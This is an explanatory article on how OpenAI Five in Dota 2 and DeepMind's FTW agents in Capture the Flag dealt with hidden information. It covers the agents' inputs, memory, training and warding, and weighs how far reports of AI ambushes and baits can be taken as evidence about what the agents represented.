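# Fog-of-war tactics in OpenAI Five and DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents

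## Hidden information in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag

OpenAI Five and the For The Win (FTW) agents are AI systems from 2018 and 2019 that learned to play team video games in which neither side sees the whole map. OpenAI, an American AI company, built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, and in April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, trained the FTW agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. People who watched or played against these systems reported ambushes, baits, hiding and attacks on the opponent's sources of vision. How much these reports establish depends on what each player could see at the time, which in turn depends on the rules of each game.

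### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march constantly along fixed roads called lanes. Players kill creeps for gold and experience, which make their heroes stronger over a game of about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's account of OpenAI Five, lists the hidden map among the main difficulties for a machine, because playing well requires making inferences from incomplete data and modeling the opponent.

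Fog of war is the part of the map that none of a team's units, buildings or wards can see. Teammates share vision, so all five players see whatever any of their heroes, creeps or towers sees. According to Dota 2 Wiki's *Vision*, a player cannot directly target an enemy in the fog, though spells that need no target can still hit it. Attacking from the fog gives the victim's team a small circle of vision around the attacker for two seconds, so hiding is most useful before the first attack.

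A hero sees in every direction, up to a distance that depends on the time of day. For most heroes this is 1800 game units by day and 800 at night, so nightfall cuts the visible area to about a fifth. Day and night last five minutes each, according to WIN.gg's *Here's how Dota 2's day/night cycle works and how to abuse it*. For scale, Valve's *Fog of War*, a guide for people who build their own maps, sets the largest workable map at 16,384 units a side.

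Terrain reduces the circle further. A hero cannot see ground higher than its own, so a hero in the river, the lowest part of the map, cannot see past the cliffs on either side, while a hero on the cliffs can see down into the river. Trees block both movement and sight, and a tree hides a wider area the closer the hero stands to it. The ranges here come from later versions of the game than those OpenAI Five played in its major matches (7.13 to 7.21d), so the exact numbers may have differed, but fog, high ground and trees worked the same way.

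Players can extend their team's vision by placing small items called wards. An observer ward currently gives vision within 1600 units, day and night, and is normally invisible to enemies, who need a sentry ward to find it. According to Dota Coach's *Sentry Ward*, a sentry ward reveals invisible units and wards within 1000 units, but only where the team already has ordinary vision, because it provides none of its own. A team that finds an observer ward can destroy it, and Hotspawn's *Ultimate Guide to Vision and Warding in Dota 2* says the killer collects a gold bounty that grows as the game goes on.

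Some abilities and items make a hero invisible to enemies, even those with a clear line of sight. Sentry wards counter most of these effects, but not Smoke of Deceit, an item that hides the user and all allied heroes within 1200 units. Dota 2 Wiki's *Smoke of Deceit* gives the current duration as 45 seconds, up from 35. A hero loses the effect sooner if it attacks or comes within 1025 units of an enemy hero or tower. Teams use smoke to cross the map together and ambush an enemy.

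People can sometimes work out that a smoke attack is coming. PC Gamer's *The Frankfurt Major's most next-level play so far* describes how the professional player w33 detected one. He had two illusions, which are weak, separately controlled copies of his hero, and he sent one to run back and forth at the top of a flight of stairs on the enemy's likely route. Smoked heroes still take up space, so when the opposing team ran past, the illusion bumped into them and hesitated, and w33 marked the spot for his teammates. He probably did this deliberately, because running an illusion up and down one staircase has almost no use except to detect invisible heroes. Few of the episodes reported about AI agents are this specific.

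### Capture the Flag

The rules of DeepMind's game are simpler. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a five-minute game between two teams, which the team with more captures wins. A player picks up the opposing team's flag by touching it, carries it home, and scores by running into their own flag, which must be in its place at the time. Players can also tag opponents with a gun-like gadget. A tagged player vanishes, then reappears (respawns) at their own base after a delay.

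A tagged player who is carrying a flag drops it on the spot. A teammate can then pick it up and carry it home, but if a player from the team that owns the flag touches it, it returns to its base immediately. When each team holds the other's flag, neither can score until someone tags a carrier, so players have a good reason to hunt for opponents they cannot see.

In Capture the Flag, each player sees only a first-person view, about 90 degrees wide and blocked by walls, and there is no fog of war like Dota 2's. The FTW agents received this view as an 84 by 84 pixel image. Teammates do not share what they see, and the agents had no way to communicate outside the game. The screen shows the status of the flags, so a player can learn that a flag has been taken without seeing it happen.

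Unlike Dota 2 heroes, who see in all directions, Capture the Flag players see only what is in front of them, so an opponent two steps behind is as well hidden as one in another room. Capture the Flag's indoor maps are flat mazes of rooms and corridors, and its outdoor maps are hilly, with rocks and bushes. The environment generated a new map for each game, so an agent could not rely on one remembered hiding place and would have to learn something more general, for instance about doorways.

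### How the agents learned

Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays, receives numerical rewards, and is adjusted by a training algorithm to make the actions that led to reward more likely. The result is a policy, a learned function that turns the agent's history of observations into probabilities of actions. In OpenAI Five, five copies of one policy controlled the five heroes.

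Recurrent memory is a set of numbers that a neural network carries forward and updates from one moment to the next. Without it, an FTW agent would have no record of an opponent who had just stepped behind a wall. OpenAI Five had recurrent memory too, and its input also included the last known data about enemy heroes who had gone out of sight.

OpenAI Five trained by self-play, with 80 per cent of its games against its own latest version and the rest against older ones. DeepMind instead trained a population of 30 agents that played with and against one another. Neither system learned its tactics by imitating people. Berner and colleagues used records of human games only to vary which items the heroes bought in training. An ambush that looks human therefore presumably arose because it earned reward against other programs with the same limits on their sight, or as a by-product of other behaviour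 that did.

A reward for winning alone gives little guidance in a game with thousands of decisions, so developers often use a shaped reward, which adds points for intermediate events. OpenAI Five received 5 points for a win, and further points for gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings, among other things. Killing an enemy hero had a reward of −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total. OpenAI Five received no points for staying unseen or for seeing more of the map, so a concealed approach could earn reward only through what it led to.

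DeepMind started from the game's own points, which players receive for events such as capturing a flag. Each FTW agent had its own weights for 13 kinds of event. Every so often, a weaker agent copied a stronger one's policy and weights, and the training process then slightly altered some of the copied weights at random. Over time this favoured weights that helped a team win.

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a trained agent's internal state to test whether a fact about the game can be read from that state. Jaderberg and colleagues did this for 200 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy acts on it.

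### Ambush, bait, vision denial and positional concealment

An *ambush* is an attack from a position the opponent could not see until too late. In Dota 2, two heroes might hide among the trees beside a lane and attack an enemy who comes to kill creeps. The SteelSeries viewers' guide mentions the trees between the lanes as cover for ambushes. In Capture the Flag, a player can stand beside a doorway and tag the flag carrier who runs through it.

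A team uses *bait* when it exposes one unit to draw an attack, so that teammates the opponent hasn't seen can strike. In Dota 2, a wounded hero might linger in the river while four teammates wait on the cliff above. Two Capture the Flag players could do much the same, with one in plain view down a corridor and the other around the corner. "Bait" is a stronger claim than "ambush" because it implies that the team exposed the unit on purpose. A wounded hero who wanders into the river and gets rescued looks the same from outside, so a commentator who calls that hero bait is assuming a reason for its being there.

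*Vision denial* means removing or avoiding the opponent's sources of sight, for example by destroying an observer ward before crossing the river. Its purpose can also be unclear, because the ward carries a bounty and OpenAI Five earned reward for gold. An agent could learn to destroy wards for the gold, as it learns to kill creeps. Capture the Flag has no direct counterpart, because it has no wards or shared sight to take away, and it has no equivalent of smoke. Tagging an opponent removes that player's view of the area until they return, but removing the player is reason enough to tag them.

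*Positional concealment* means staying where the opponent cannot see. A Dota 2 hero may do this on high ground, behind trees or beyond the enemy's vision range at night, and the aim may be to escape rather than attack. In Capture the Flag, an agent can stay behind a wall or behind an opponent's back. An agent doing what DeepMind called opponent base camping, which is waiting in the other team's base until their flag reappears, may be in full view the whole time, so waiting alone does not count as concealment.

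### Four levels of evidence

A report that an agent ambushed somebody can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The event happened.
2. It worked because the opponent could not see.
3. The agent's choice depends on what the opponent can see.
4. The agent represents what the opponent knows or expects.

In a hypothetical Dota 2 match, a human player walks her hero up a lane at night. An AI agent's hero stands a few hundred units to the side, behind a row of trees. As she draws level, the agent's hero comes through a gap, stuns her hero and kills it within three seconds. The commentator calls it a beautiful ambush.

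A viewer can settle the first claim with a replay, which records where every unit was. The replay shows whether the attacker stood behind the trees, whether the victim's team could see it, and whether the victim's hero died. This is worth checking because commentators usually see both teams at once and may think a hero is hidden when it is in view of an enemy ward.

Whether the kill worked because the victim could not see the attacker depends on what would have happened if she had. If she had spotted the attacker five seconds earlier, she might have turned back. But the attacker might have been strong enough to catch and kill her in the open, or she might have been hurrying to save a tower and taken the risk anyway. The replay gives some clues, for instance if she had retreated from visible attackers earlier in the game but walked straight on this time. Enough clues can make it likely that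 the kill worked because she could not see the attacker. They would be equally good evidence of this if the attacker had been moving at random, because they concern only the victim's behavior.

The third claim concerns the agent. Testing it requires knowing whether the agent would still have stood there if an observer ward had covered the trees, the agent's team had already detected the ward, and everything else had been the same. One replay shows only one choice in one situation, so it isn't enough to tell. A large collection of replays would help somewhat, but games in which the victim's team has a ward in the right place will differ in other ways too (that team may well be ahead). A researcher who can run the agent can change only the ward. Without that access, it is easy to read too much into a single move. Berner and colleagues make a similar point about OpenAI Five. When it attacks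 a tower, an observer cannot readily tell whether it planned to destroy the tower or was dealing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds.

Even if the agent waits elsewhere when a ward covers the trees, it may have no representation of what the victim knows. It could respond quite well to the opponent's sight by following a rule about terrain, time and objects, such as "At night, stand beside trees, away from visible enemy wards."

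The two possibilities would lead to different behavior if the victim glimpsed the attacker ten seconds before it slipped behind the trees. She could no longer see it, but she would know it was near. An agent that responds only to current lines of sight would wait as before, while an agent that represents her knowledge would have reason to move, or to act as though she will hesitate. The invented kill includes no such glimpse, so its replay has no bearing on the fourth claim. A probe might find signs that the agent represents her knowledge, though it would have the same limit as all probes.

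The levels are not strictly cumulative, because the third claim can hold when the second fails. For example, an agent might choose its position because of what the victim can see, then win a fight it would have won anyway. The same is true if a well-hidden attack goes wrong.

A more mundane explanation also fits the replay. OpenAI Five earned reward for gold and experience, and its training discounted later rewards, which favored shorter walks between sources of gold. Trees block movement, so the short routes between lanes run through gaps in the woods, where a hero is often out of sight without trying to hide. A hero that takes the shortest path and tends to attack weak enemies within reach could come out beside a lone opponent and kill her without taking any account of what she can see. If the hero had stopped behind the trees and waited, these two habits would not fully explain its behavior,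 though it might have been recovering health or waiting for an ability to recharge.

There is some evidence for this explanation. OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human players do, which would produce more surprise encounters whatever the reason for the movement. The FTW agents had habitual routes that people could learn. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to play against a pair of FTW agents on one complicated map. After six hours, the testers won consistently by mapping the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of the time.

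Fog of war can also give an agent a habit. In self-play, a route through the woods may lead to more kills than a route along the lane because opponents often fail to see the agent coming, and training will then make the agent more likely to take the woods route. The agent might still take that route when it is in full view of an enemy ward.

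## What OpenAI Five knew about enemies it could not see

OpenAI Five received the state of the game as lists of numbers rather than screen images. Dota 2 updates 30 times a second, and code called the encoder produced these lists at every fourth update, or 7.5 times a second. Berner and colleagues call each of these moments a timestep. At every timestep, each hero's copy of the neural network received 1,200 values that named a category, such as a type of item, and 14,534 that gave a quantity or a yes-or-no answer. Anything the network took into account about a hidden enemy had to come from these numbers or from its memory of earlier ones.

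### The input at each timestep

Most of the values described units. The encoder had room for 189 units: for each team 5 heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards and a courier (which carries items from the shop), plus 15 neutral creatures. Each unit had 43 basic values, including its position, the direction it faced, its movement speed and its recent health. If the team could see too few units of one kind to fill the places for it, the encoder filled the rest with zeros. An enemy creep that walked into the fog therefore disappeared from the input, just as if it had died.

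While an enemy hero was in the fog, OpenAI Five's encoder repeated the data from the last timestep at which the team had seen it. The input also included a flag for whether the hero was currently visible and the time since the team last saw it. Without these, a hero who had left would have looked much like one standing still.

The encoder also divided the map into a coarse grid of 10 by 10 tiles. For each tile, it gave the fraction the team could see, the number of enemy heroes, and the number of creeps and wards belonging to each side, presumably counting only the enemy wards the team had detected. The visible fractions roughly map the team's fog. In principle, the network could use them to narrow down where a missing hero was, because a hero who does not appear in a fully visible tile is probably somewhere else.

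OpenAI tried to give the network only information that a human player could get, but the network received all of it at once, while a human has to move the camera and click on things. This difference matters for the second level of evidence, that a surprise worked because the opponent could not see the attacker. A human team may have vision of an approaching hero and still not notice it, so some apparent ambushes of humans could have worked because the players weren't paying attention. OpenAI Five could not overlook a visible enemy this way, because the hero's current position was in its input at the next timestep. It could then respond between 167 and 267 milliseconds after the enemy appeared. Fog could still leave it too little time to retreat or gather its heroes before a fight.

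### A hero unseen for ten seconds

If an enemy hero walks behind some trees and stays out of sight for ten seconds, OpenAI Five receives 75 observations of that hero, all with the same position, while the recorded time since it was last seen rises from zero to ten seconds.

Ten seconds after vanishing, an enemy hero moving at an assumed 300 game units a second could be anywhere within 3,000 units of where it was last seen. That is well beyond the 1,800 units that most heroes can see by day. A circle of that radius covers about 28 million square units, roughly a tenth of the largest workable Dota 2 map. Cliffs and trees would reduce the area, but a hero who teleported could be outside it. After only two seconds, the radius is 600 units and the last seen position is still a good guide. After thirty seconds, the radius is 9,000 units, more than half the width of the largest map, and the last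 seen position has little value except as a clue to where the hero was heading.

OpenAI Five's input contained enough information to estimate where an unseen enemy hero could be. It included the hero's last seen position, the direction it faced, its movement speed and the time since it was last seen. Multiplying speed by time gives the radius within which the hero could have moved. Berner and colleagues do not report whether the trained policy did anything equivalent. It could have learned a cruder rule, such as retreating from a lane when several enemies have been out of sight for more than ten seconds. That rule would often look like anticipation of an ambush, without any estimate of where the attackers are.

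### No input for being seen

A hero hiding from an enemy needs to know whether the enemy can see it, but the published list of inputs appears to have no entry for this. The closest is the "in sight" flag, which exists for all ten heroes. It presumably means that a hero is visible to the team receiving the input, so it would always be yes for that team's own heroes.

The network could still infer a good deal about whether an enemy could see its hero. Its input included the height of each visible unit, the elevation of the ground near the hero, and whether it was day or night. If a hero is on a cliff at night and an enemy is in the river 1,000 units away, the enemy is on lower ground and its night vision reaches only 800 units, so it cannot see the hero unless one of its teammates or wards can. A network that had played enough games in such places could learn this pattern without any general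 concept of sight.

It is harder to tell what OpenAI Five knew about trees. They were not listed among the 189 units in its input, but the input did mark whether nearby ground was passable, and a patch of impassable ground on the same level might well be trees. When OpenAI team members answered players' questions on Reddit in April 2019, one who posted as nadipity said that they had started out "not telling them about all the trees in the game". Nadipity was discussing an item that heroes use on trees, and did not say what the policy had learned about hiding behind them.

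An enemy's behavior also gives clues about whether it has seen the hero. An enemy that turns towards the hero, attacks it or runs away probably has. OpenAI Five's input included the directions units faced and an estimate of whether each unit was attacking the hero. These clues are the only way to suspect an undetected observer ward, but they appear only after the attempt to hide has failed.

OpenAI Five's input included how long ago it had last seen each enemy hero, but not how long ago the enemy had last seen each of its own heroes. When two heroes meet on level ground by day, they usually lose sight of each other at about the same time, so the first figure can stand in for the second. But it is a poor substitute when only one side can see the other, as happens with high ground, hidden wards and invisible heroes, and ambushes are most likely in these situations.

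Even with the missing input, the agent's choice could depend on what the opponent can see, which is the third level of evidence. Terrain, light and the positions of visible enemies might provide enough information. The fourth level, a representation of what the opponent knows, is more demanding. If a victim had glimpsed the attacker ten seconds earlier, the network would have needed to retain that fact, because the input did not record it.

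### Memory

The network's recurrent memory was a 4,096-unit LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that learns which stored numbers to keep, overwrite and pass on. The LSTM accounted for 84 per cent of the model's parameters. Each of the five heroes had its own memory, which lasted the whole game.

Training adjusted this memory over much shorter stretches. The algorithm cut games into windows of 16 timesteps, or about 2.1 seconds. Within a window, it could trace how a number stored at the first timestep affected an action at the last, and change the network accordingly. Stored numbers carried over from one window to the next, but the algorithm could not trace effects back past the start of a window. It therefore never directly corrected the network for losing information it had received ten seconds, or nearly five windows, earlier.

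The network may still have remembered facts for longer than two seconds. It learned to estimate future reward as well as choose actions, and a fact that improves this estimate at the end of a window is useful to store at the start. A network that learns to keep such facts for two seconds may also keep them for twenty. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) suggested that the LSTM was one of the few things that could keep the agent's actions consistent over longer stretches of a game, so it should contain information about the agent's plans.

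The encoder repeated a hidden enemy hero's last seen position at every timestep, so the network did not have to remember it. The network would need its own memory to keep track of how the hero had been moving before it vanished, and of hidden units other than heroes. For example, if a sentry ward revealed an enemy observer ward and then ran out, the observer ward would drop out of the input. To keep avoiding that spot, the network would have to remember the ward or have learned that players often place wards there.

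### Changes during training

OpenAI changed the inputs several times during training, using a method it called surgery, which carries a trained network over to new inputs or game rules without starting again. In the simplest case, engineers added an input with its weights set to zero, so it had no effect at first, and training then increased the weights if the information proved useful. Berner and colleagues list the major changes with their dates, and three of them relate, or may relate, to hidden information. The table lists these three with the main matches and a change to the size of the memory.

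| Date | Change or match |
|---|---|
| 5 and 9 August 2018 | Matches against a team of commentators and against Team Secret |
| 18 August 2018 | OpenAI removes "cheating" observations |
| 22 and 23 August 2018 | Two matches at The International, Dota 2's annual championship |
| 26 August 2018 | OpenAI doubles the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units |
| 28 November 2018 | OpenAI improves the observation of stale enemy heroes |
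| 14 December 2018 | OpenAI adds "line of sight information" |
| 13 April 2019 | Matches against OG |

The word "cheating" is in quotation marks in the original list, and Berner and colleagues do not explain it there. When they describe the connection to the game, they write that the programming interface blocked requests for anything in the fog, which kept them from cheating by accident, and they refer the reader to an appendix of bloopers for an exception. That appendix has three stories, none of which concerns hidden information. They are about learning rates that the team chose under time pressure before The International, a set of parameters that worked better as zeros, and an item that disrupted training when OpenAI repeated the experiment.

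A diagram of the network from OpenAI (2018), dated 6 August, includes the cost and cooldown of buyback among the inputs for heroes. (Buyback lets a dead player pay gold to return at once.) The 2019 list gives these values for allied heroes only. The earlier network may have received them for enemies too, and OpenAI may have removed them because opponents should not know them. This is only a guess, because the diagram does not show whether these inputs covered both teams, and OpenAI may have rearranged them in December, when it gave the policy control of buyback.

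If the removed inputs were of this kind, they would have had little to do with ambushes. But if they included anything about the positions of hidden heroes, a surprise attack on 5 or 9 August could have relied on information that no human player had. This is less likely because the interface did not report what was in the fog, though the reference to an exception means that something may have got through. Reports from those two dates are therefore weaker evidence about play under fog than reports from The International onwards. The two defeats at The International are not a good measure of how much the inputs had helped, since OpenAI changed other rules on the same day and Team Secret had already beaten the system twice.

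The November change may have mattered more. OpenAI's August diagram includes a timer for how long ago the team last saw the enemy courier, but no such timer for enemy heroes and no "in sight" flag. Its list of hero inputs ends in "etc.", so the system may already have had both. If OpenAI added them in November, the agents that played in August received old positions without their age, and had to rely on memory to tell a hero who had just vanished from one who had been missing for half a minute. The system that played OG had both the flag and the timer.

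The 2019 list has no input that tells a hero whether an enemy can see it, although "line of sight information" sounds like one. The phrase may refer to the "in sight" flag, or to four values that count the creeps and heroes standing in a line between the player's hero and another hero, which are useful for judging whether something will block a shot.

### Surprise attacks in self-play

The same policy controlled both teams in most of OpenAI Five's training games, so later versions of the policy would face any trick that one side discovered.

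Suppose an early version of the policy happens to wait behind the trees beside a lane and kills a hero who comes past. The attackers gain reward and the victim loses it. OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so whatever helped one team hurt the other. The next update makes waiting behind those trees a little more likely. It also makes walking past them a little less likely, at least when the enemies' clocks show that they have been missing for a while. As later versions get better at avoiding the ambush, it earns less reward, and the policy may use it less often or move it somewhere else.

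Training of this kind can go round in circles. Once ambushes are rare, caution is a waste of time and the policy may lose it, after which ambushes work again. This is one reason for the games against past versions, which Berner and colleagues included so that the agent would not forget how to play against a wide range of opponents. Every ten iterations, the training system added the current version to a pool. It gave each past version *i* a quality score *q*ᵢ and chose it as an opponent with probability *p*ᵢ proportional to *e* raised to the power *q*ᵢ. When the current agent beat a past version, that version's score fell:

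*q*ᵢ ← *q*ᵢ − 0.01 / (*N p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of past versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same, so an old version whose ambushes still won games would stay in use, while versions the current agent had learned to beat gradually dropped out of use.

An ambush that was still common at the end of training had probably kept working against opponents with long experience of it, so it is less likely to be an accident. But it could still be a habit that doesn't take into account what the opponent knows.

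The defence can be just as simple, and it covers only the tactics that the training opponents used. In the Reddit discussion that nadipity took part in, one player complained that OpenAI Five reacted to what it saw and did not seem to reason that missing enemies were probably planning an attack. Susan Zhang of OpenAI replied that it was hard to map the system's play onto human reasoning, and that it had learned to counter strategies it developed during training. If she is right, it should have been well prepared for ambushes it used itself and less so for ones that only humans tried. Her reply does not settle whether the network represented hidden enemies.

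### What researchers read from the memory

One way to find out is to look inside the network. Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to make predictions from the LSTM's output. These are probes in the broad sense, although they predicted the future, while DeepMind's classifiers tested for facts about the game so far. They had three targets:

- whether the team would win;
- where each hero would rank among its teammates in total wealth at the end of the game;
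- which enemy buildings each hero would soon help to destroy.

The win prediction slightly influenced the LSTM's training, so the LSTM was to some extent directly trained to store information about who would win. The other predictions did not influence its training.

Raiman and colleagues, all members of the team that built OpenAI Five, extended this method. Their probes, which they called hidden state decoders, also predicted future gold, kills and deaths, the places each hero would reach, and the loss of the team's own buildings. Training used 34-second slices of a game, and many of the events they wanted to predict came after the slice ended, so they used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice as a substitute for the rest of the game.

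For an event such as the fall of a tower, the correct answer at time *t* was

*y*ₜ = max(γ *y*ₜ₊₁, *x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is 1 if the event happens at the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The answer is 1 just before the event and shrinks with distance from it. For an event ten seconds away, or 75 timesteps, it is about 0.92, and for one a minute away about 0.61. A high output therefore means that the event is both likely and near.

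Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using versions of the network from different points in training. Predictions of which buildings a team would destroy were most accurate after about 10,000 versions, while predictions of what the enemy team would destroy kept improving until the end, at 56,000 versions. With later versions, the decoders could also predict correctly further ahead, and the researchers concluded that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds in advance.

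The enemy predictions come closest to a model of the opponent, since they concern what the other team will do. However, a decoder can predict the loss of a tower from what is visible, for instance if the tower is badly damaged and its defenders are dead. Raiman and colleagues compared older and newer versions of the network, but did not compare a decoder that reads the memory with one that reads only the current input, so their results do not separate what the network remembered from what it could see at that moment.

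Neither study tested whether the memory contained a hidden enemy's present position, whether it registered that an enemy could see the hero, or whether it represented what the opponents knew or expected. Raiman and colleagues attribute some of the decoders' mistakes to partial information. The death prediction might have provided evidence about hidden enemies, because it could rise before an attacker came into view. In their example, it rises while a hero is running from attackers and falls as the hero escapes, but they don't report how it behaved before ambushes. Even an early rise wouldn't by itself show that the network had estimated who was nearby, because it could have learned simply that lone heroes deep in enemy territory tend to die.

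The data for a better test probably existed. In self-play, OpenAI's software prepared inputs for both teams, so when a hero was hidden from the enemy team, its true position was still in its own team's input. The enemy team's input also had an "in sight" flag that recorded whether that team could see the hero, which the hero's own input did not show.

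## Wards, smoke and invisibility in OpenAI Five's play

Wards and smoke mainly control what each team can see, so they could give clearer evidence about an agent's tactics than a hero standing behind some trees. However, OpenAI's engineers scripted some of the decisions involved, so OpenAI Five did not learn all of its behavior with wards.

### Scripted and learned decisions

| Decision | Script or policy |
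|---|---|
| What each hero buys, and in what order | Script |
| Which hero buys the team's wards | Script, using a prediction from the network |
| Which items a hero keeps ready for use | Script |
| When and where to place an observer ward | Policy |
| When to use smoke or a sentry ward | Probably policy, if a hero carried one |
| Whether to attack an enemy ward that the team has detected | Policy |

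In human teams, the heroes who will end the game with the least wealth usually buy the wards. OpenAI's script copied this custom, using the network's prediction of each hero's final wealth rank within the team. The policy had a purchase action for heroes near a shop, but the script determined what they bought.

A script replaced the consumables a hero used up, such as healing items, until a certain point in the game. Berner and colleagues do not say whether this rule covered wards and smoke. If it did, the team would have run out of them late in the game regardless of what the policy had learned. Another script kept roughly the six most valuable items ready for use and put up to three others in a backpack, where the hero could not use them. Wards and smoke are cheap, so a hero with enough expensive items could have been carrying a ward it could not place.

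To place an observer ward, the policy had to select that action and then one of 81 points on a small grid centred on the hero. The ward's location therefore depended in large part on where the hero walked.

It is less clear whether the policy or the script decided when to use smoke and sentry wards. Berner and colleagues include using a hero's items among the policy's actions, and their list of scripted actions does not include using smoke or sentry wards. If a hero had smoke ready, the policy presumably chose when to use it, but the heroes may never have had any. In October 2018, OpenAI added the shop's stock of certain items to the network's input. The final list covers smoke, observer wards and a gem that reveals invisible units, but not sentry wards. Smoke's inclusion suggests that it was available in the games OpenAI Five played, but not that the script bought it.

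The policy could attack any unit in its input, including enemy wards that the team had detected. Berner and colleagues do not report whether or how often OpenAI Five attacked wards.

### When OpenAI lifted the restrictions

OpenAI Five played its first games against human teams without wards or invisibility. When OpenAI (2018) announced the system on 25 June, it called wards a central component of professional play and said it was working to add them. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported the same day that the rules also restricted invisibility, and Berner and colleagues label the games of 6 June "no invis". The invisibility ban applied to consumables, which would include smoke, and none of the five heroes in those games could turn invisible unaided. The online magazine Inverse cited the ban on warding as one of the main reasons to doubt the system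 was ready for top-level play.

In July, OpenAI announced a public match for 5 August, known as the Benchmark, and said it had added wards. It also expanded the hero pool from five to 18, including Riki and Slark, who can both turn invisible. The human players used invisibility to escape during the match, so the ban had ended by then, and Berner and colleagues no longer list invisibility among the restrictions.

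On 5 August, teams still could not use Scan, an ability that checks part of the map for enemy heroes, or scout with their couriers. Later that month, OpenAI replaced each team's five invulnerable couriers with one that enemies could kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) described the invulnerable couriers as the last major restriction separating its games from what most professionals consider real Dota.

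Berner and colleagues name only two limitations for the final system: a pool of 17 heroes and a ban on items that let a player control several units at once. OG could therefore use wards, smoke and invisibility in April 2019. By then OpenAI Five had trained with wards for more than eight months, up from at most six weeks at the time of the Benchmark.

### Why warding is hard to learn

Heroes place wards very rarely. If a team places 20 in a 45-minute game, and each of its five heroes chooses about 20,000 actions in that time, only about one action in 5,000 places a ward. The training algorithm could adjust the output for ward positions only from those actions, because it ignored any output that didn't affect the chosen action.

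In a post published the day after the Benchmark, OpenAI (2018) explained that the network had originally used the same output to choose where to move and where to place a ward. The network often dropped wards in the direction the hero seemed to be going, and OpenAI suspected that the output was devoted mainly to movement. The engineers therefore copied the output so that one version could specialise in movement and the other in wards. Both started with the same parameters, so the split could improve ward placement only after further training. OpenAI's network diagram from 6 August shows the separate outputs, but OpenAI does not say how long before the match it made the change.

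The benefit of a ward also comes late. OpenAI Five received no reward for vision itself, so a ward might bring a reward only two minutes later, when a teammate sees an enemy coming and kills it. At the start of the training run that OpenAI described in June 2018, a reward lost half its value for every 46 seconds of delay, so a reward two minutes away counted for about 16 per cent of its full value. OpenAI later lengthened the half-life to five minutes, which raised this to 76 per cent.

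Even then, the algorithm could not credit the ward directly for the kill. It used a standard method called generalized advantage estimation, which gives an action at time *t* the credit

*A*ₜ = Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ (*r*ₜ₊ₖ + γ*V*ₜ₊ₖ₊₁ − *V*ₜ₊ₖ)

where *r* is the reward, *V* is the network's own estimate of future reward, γ sets how quickly future rewards lose value, and *k* counts timesteps after the action. The expression in the second pair of brackets measures how much better or worse things went at one timestep than the network had estimated. OpenAI set λ to 0.95, so the weight on these surprises fell by at least 5 per cent per timestep. Two minutes is 900 timesteps, by which point the weight is practically zero.

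A good ward could earn credit only if the network's estimate of future reward rose within seconds of the hero placing it. This required the network to have already learned that teams with a ward in such a place tend to do better. It could learn this because its input included both the team's wards and the area the team could see. But one ward affects the rest of a game much less than a lost fight does, so the network would need a great many games to detect the ward's effect.

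The hero that places a ward is often not the one that benefits. OpenAI dealt with this through a setting called team spirit, which determined how much of their rewards the heroes shared. If hero *i* earned ρᵢ and the average for the team was ρ̄, the hero received

*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is team spirit. When a teammate earned one point thanks to the ward, the hero that placed it received τ/5. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, which increased this share from 0.06 to 0.2 points. At the higher setting, though, the other three heroes received 0.2 points as well, so the reward did little to single out the hero whose ward had helped.

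A policy can also stop using an action before it learns when the action is useful. Berner and colleagues report that when they gave the agent control of a new action, it sometimes quickly learned never to take that action. The agent then missed the few situations where the action would have helped, and it could lose or fail to learn other skills that depended on it. The researchers tried to prevent this by introducing new actions gradually, in a growing share of the training games. They do not say that this happened with wards, and OpenAI Five evidently kept placing observer wards, since the complaints were about where it put them and how many it used. A lack of sentry wards or smoke would be harder to interpret, because the policy might have stopped using them or the script might never have bought them.

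### What observers said about its play

On 4 August 2018, the day before the Benchmark, Smerity's *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark* listed the system's use of wards as something to watch for and called finding and killing enemy wards an important tactic in itself. MoonMeander, one of the human players, told a reporter before the match that his team would have to use the fog, items and skills in ways the system would not expect.

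In the second game, the humans escaped from several fights by turning invisible and met little resistance, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. The reporter also wrote that OpenAI Five often placed wards in awkward spots where they were useless, and that OpenAI knew about these weaknesses and was working on them. The humans still lost in under 25 minutes. Afterwards they praised the system's speed and its judgement about when to attack, and Fogged estimated that they would have about a five per cent chance of beating it if it could choose its own heroes.

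The complaint about wards came up again at The International, where OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming on 22 August and to a team of Chinese stars on 23 August. In *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity*, gabhernandez (2018) praised OpenAI Five's teamwork but wrote that it sometimes placed numerous wards in questionable locations. gabhernandez does not say which game this was. The article is dated 20 August, before both games, so either the date is wrong or the site updated the text.

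Irpan (2019) reports that N0tail of OG, interviewed by the commentator Purge after losing to OpenAI Five on 13 April 2019, said OG would win at least one of five further games and would win very reliably if it could play 50. N0tail later added that the system had exploitable flaws in how it played around vision. Irpan's account is second-hand and does not say what the flaws were. They could have involved wards, invisible heroes or where OpenAI Five moved its heroes. But N0tail had just played against the system, and in the first game OG had chosen Riki, a hero that Berner and colleagues say humans and OpenAI Five play very differently.

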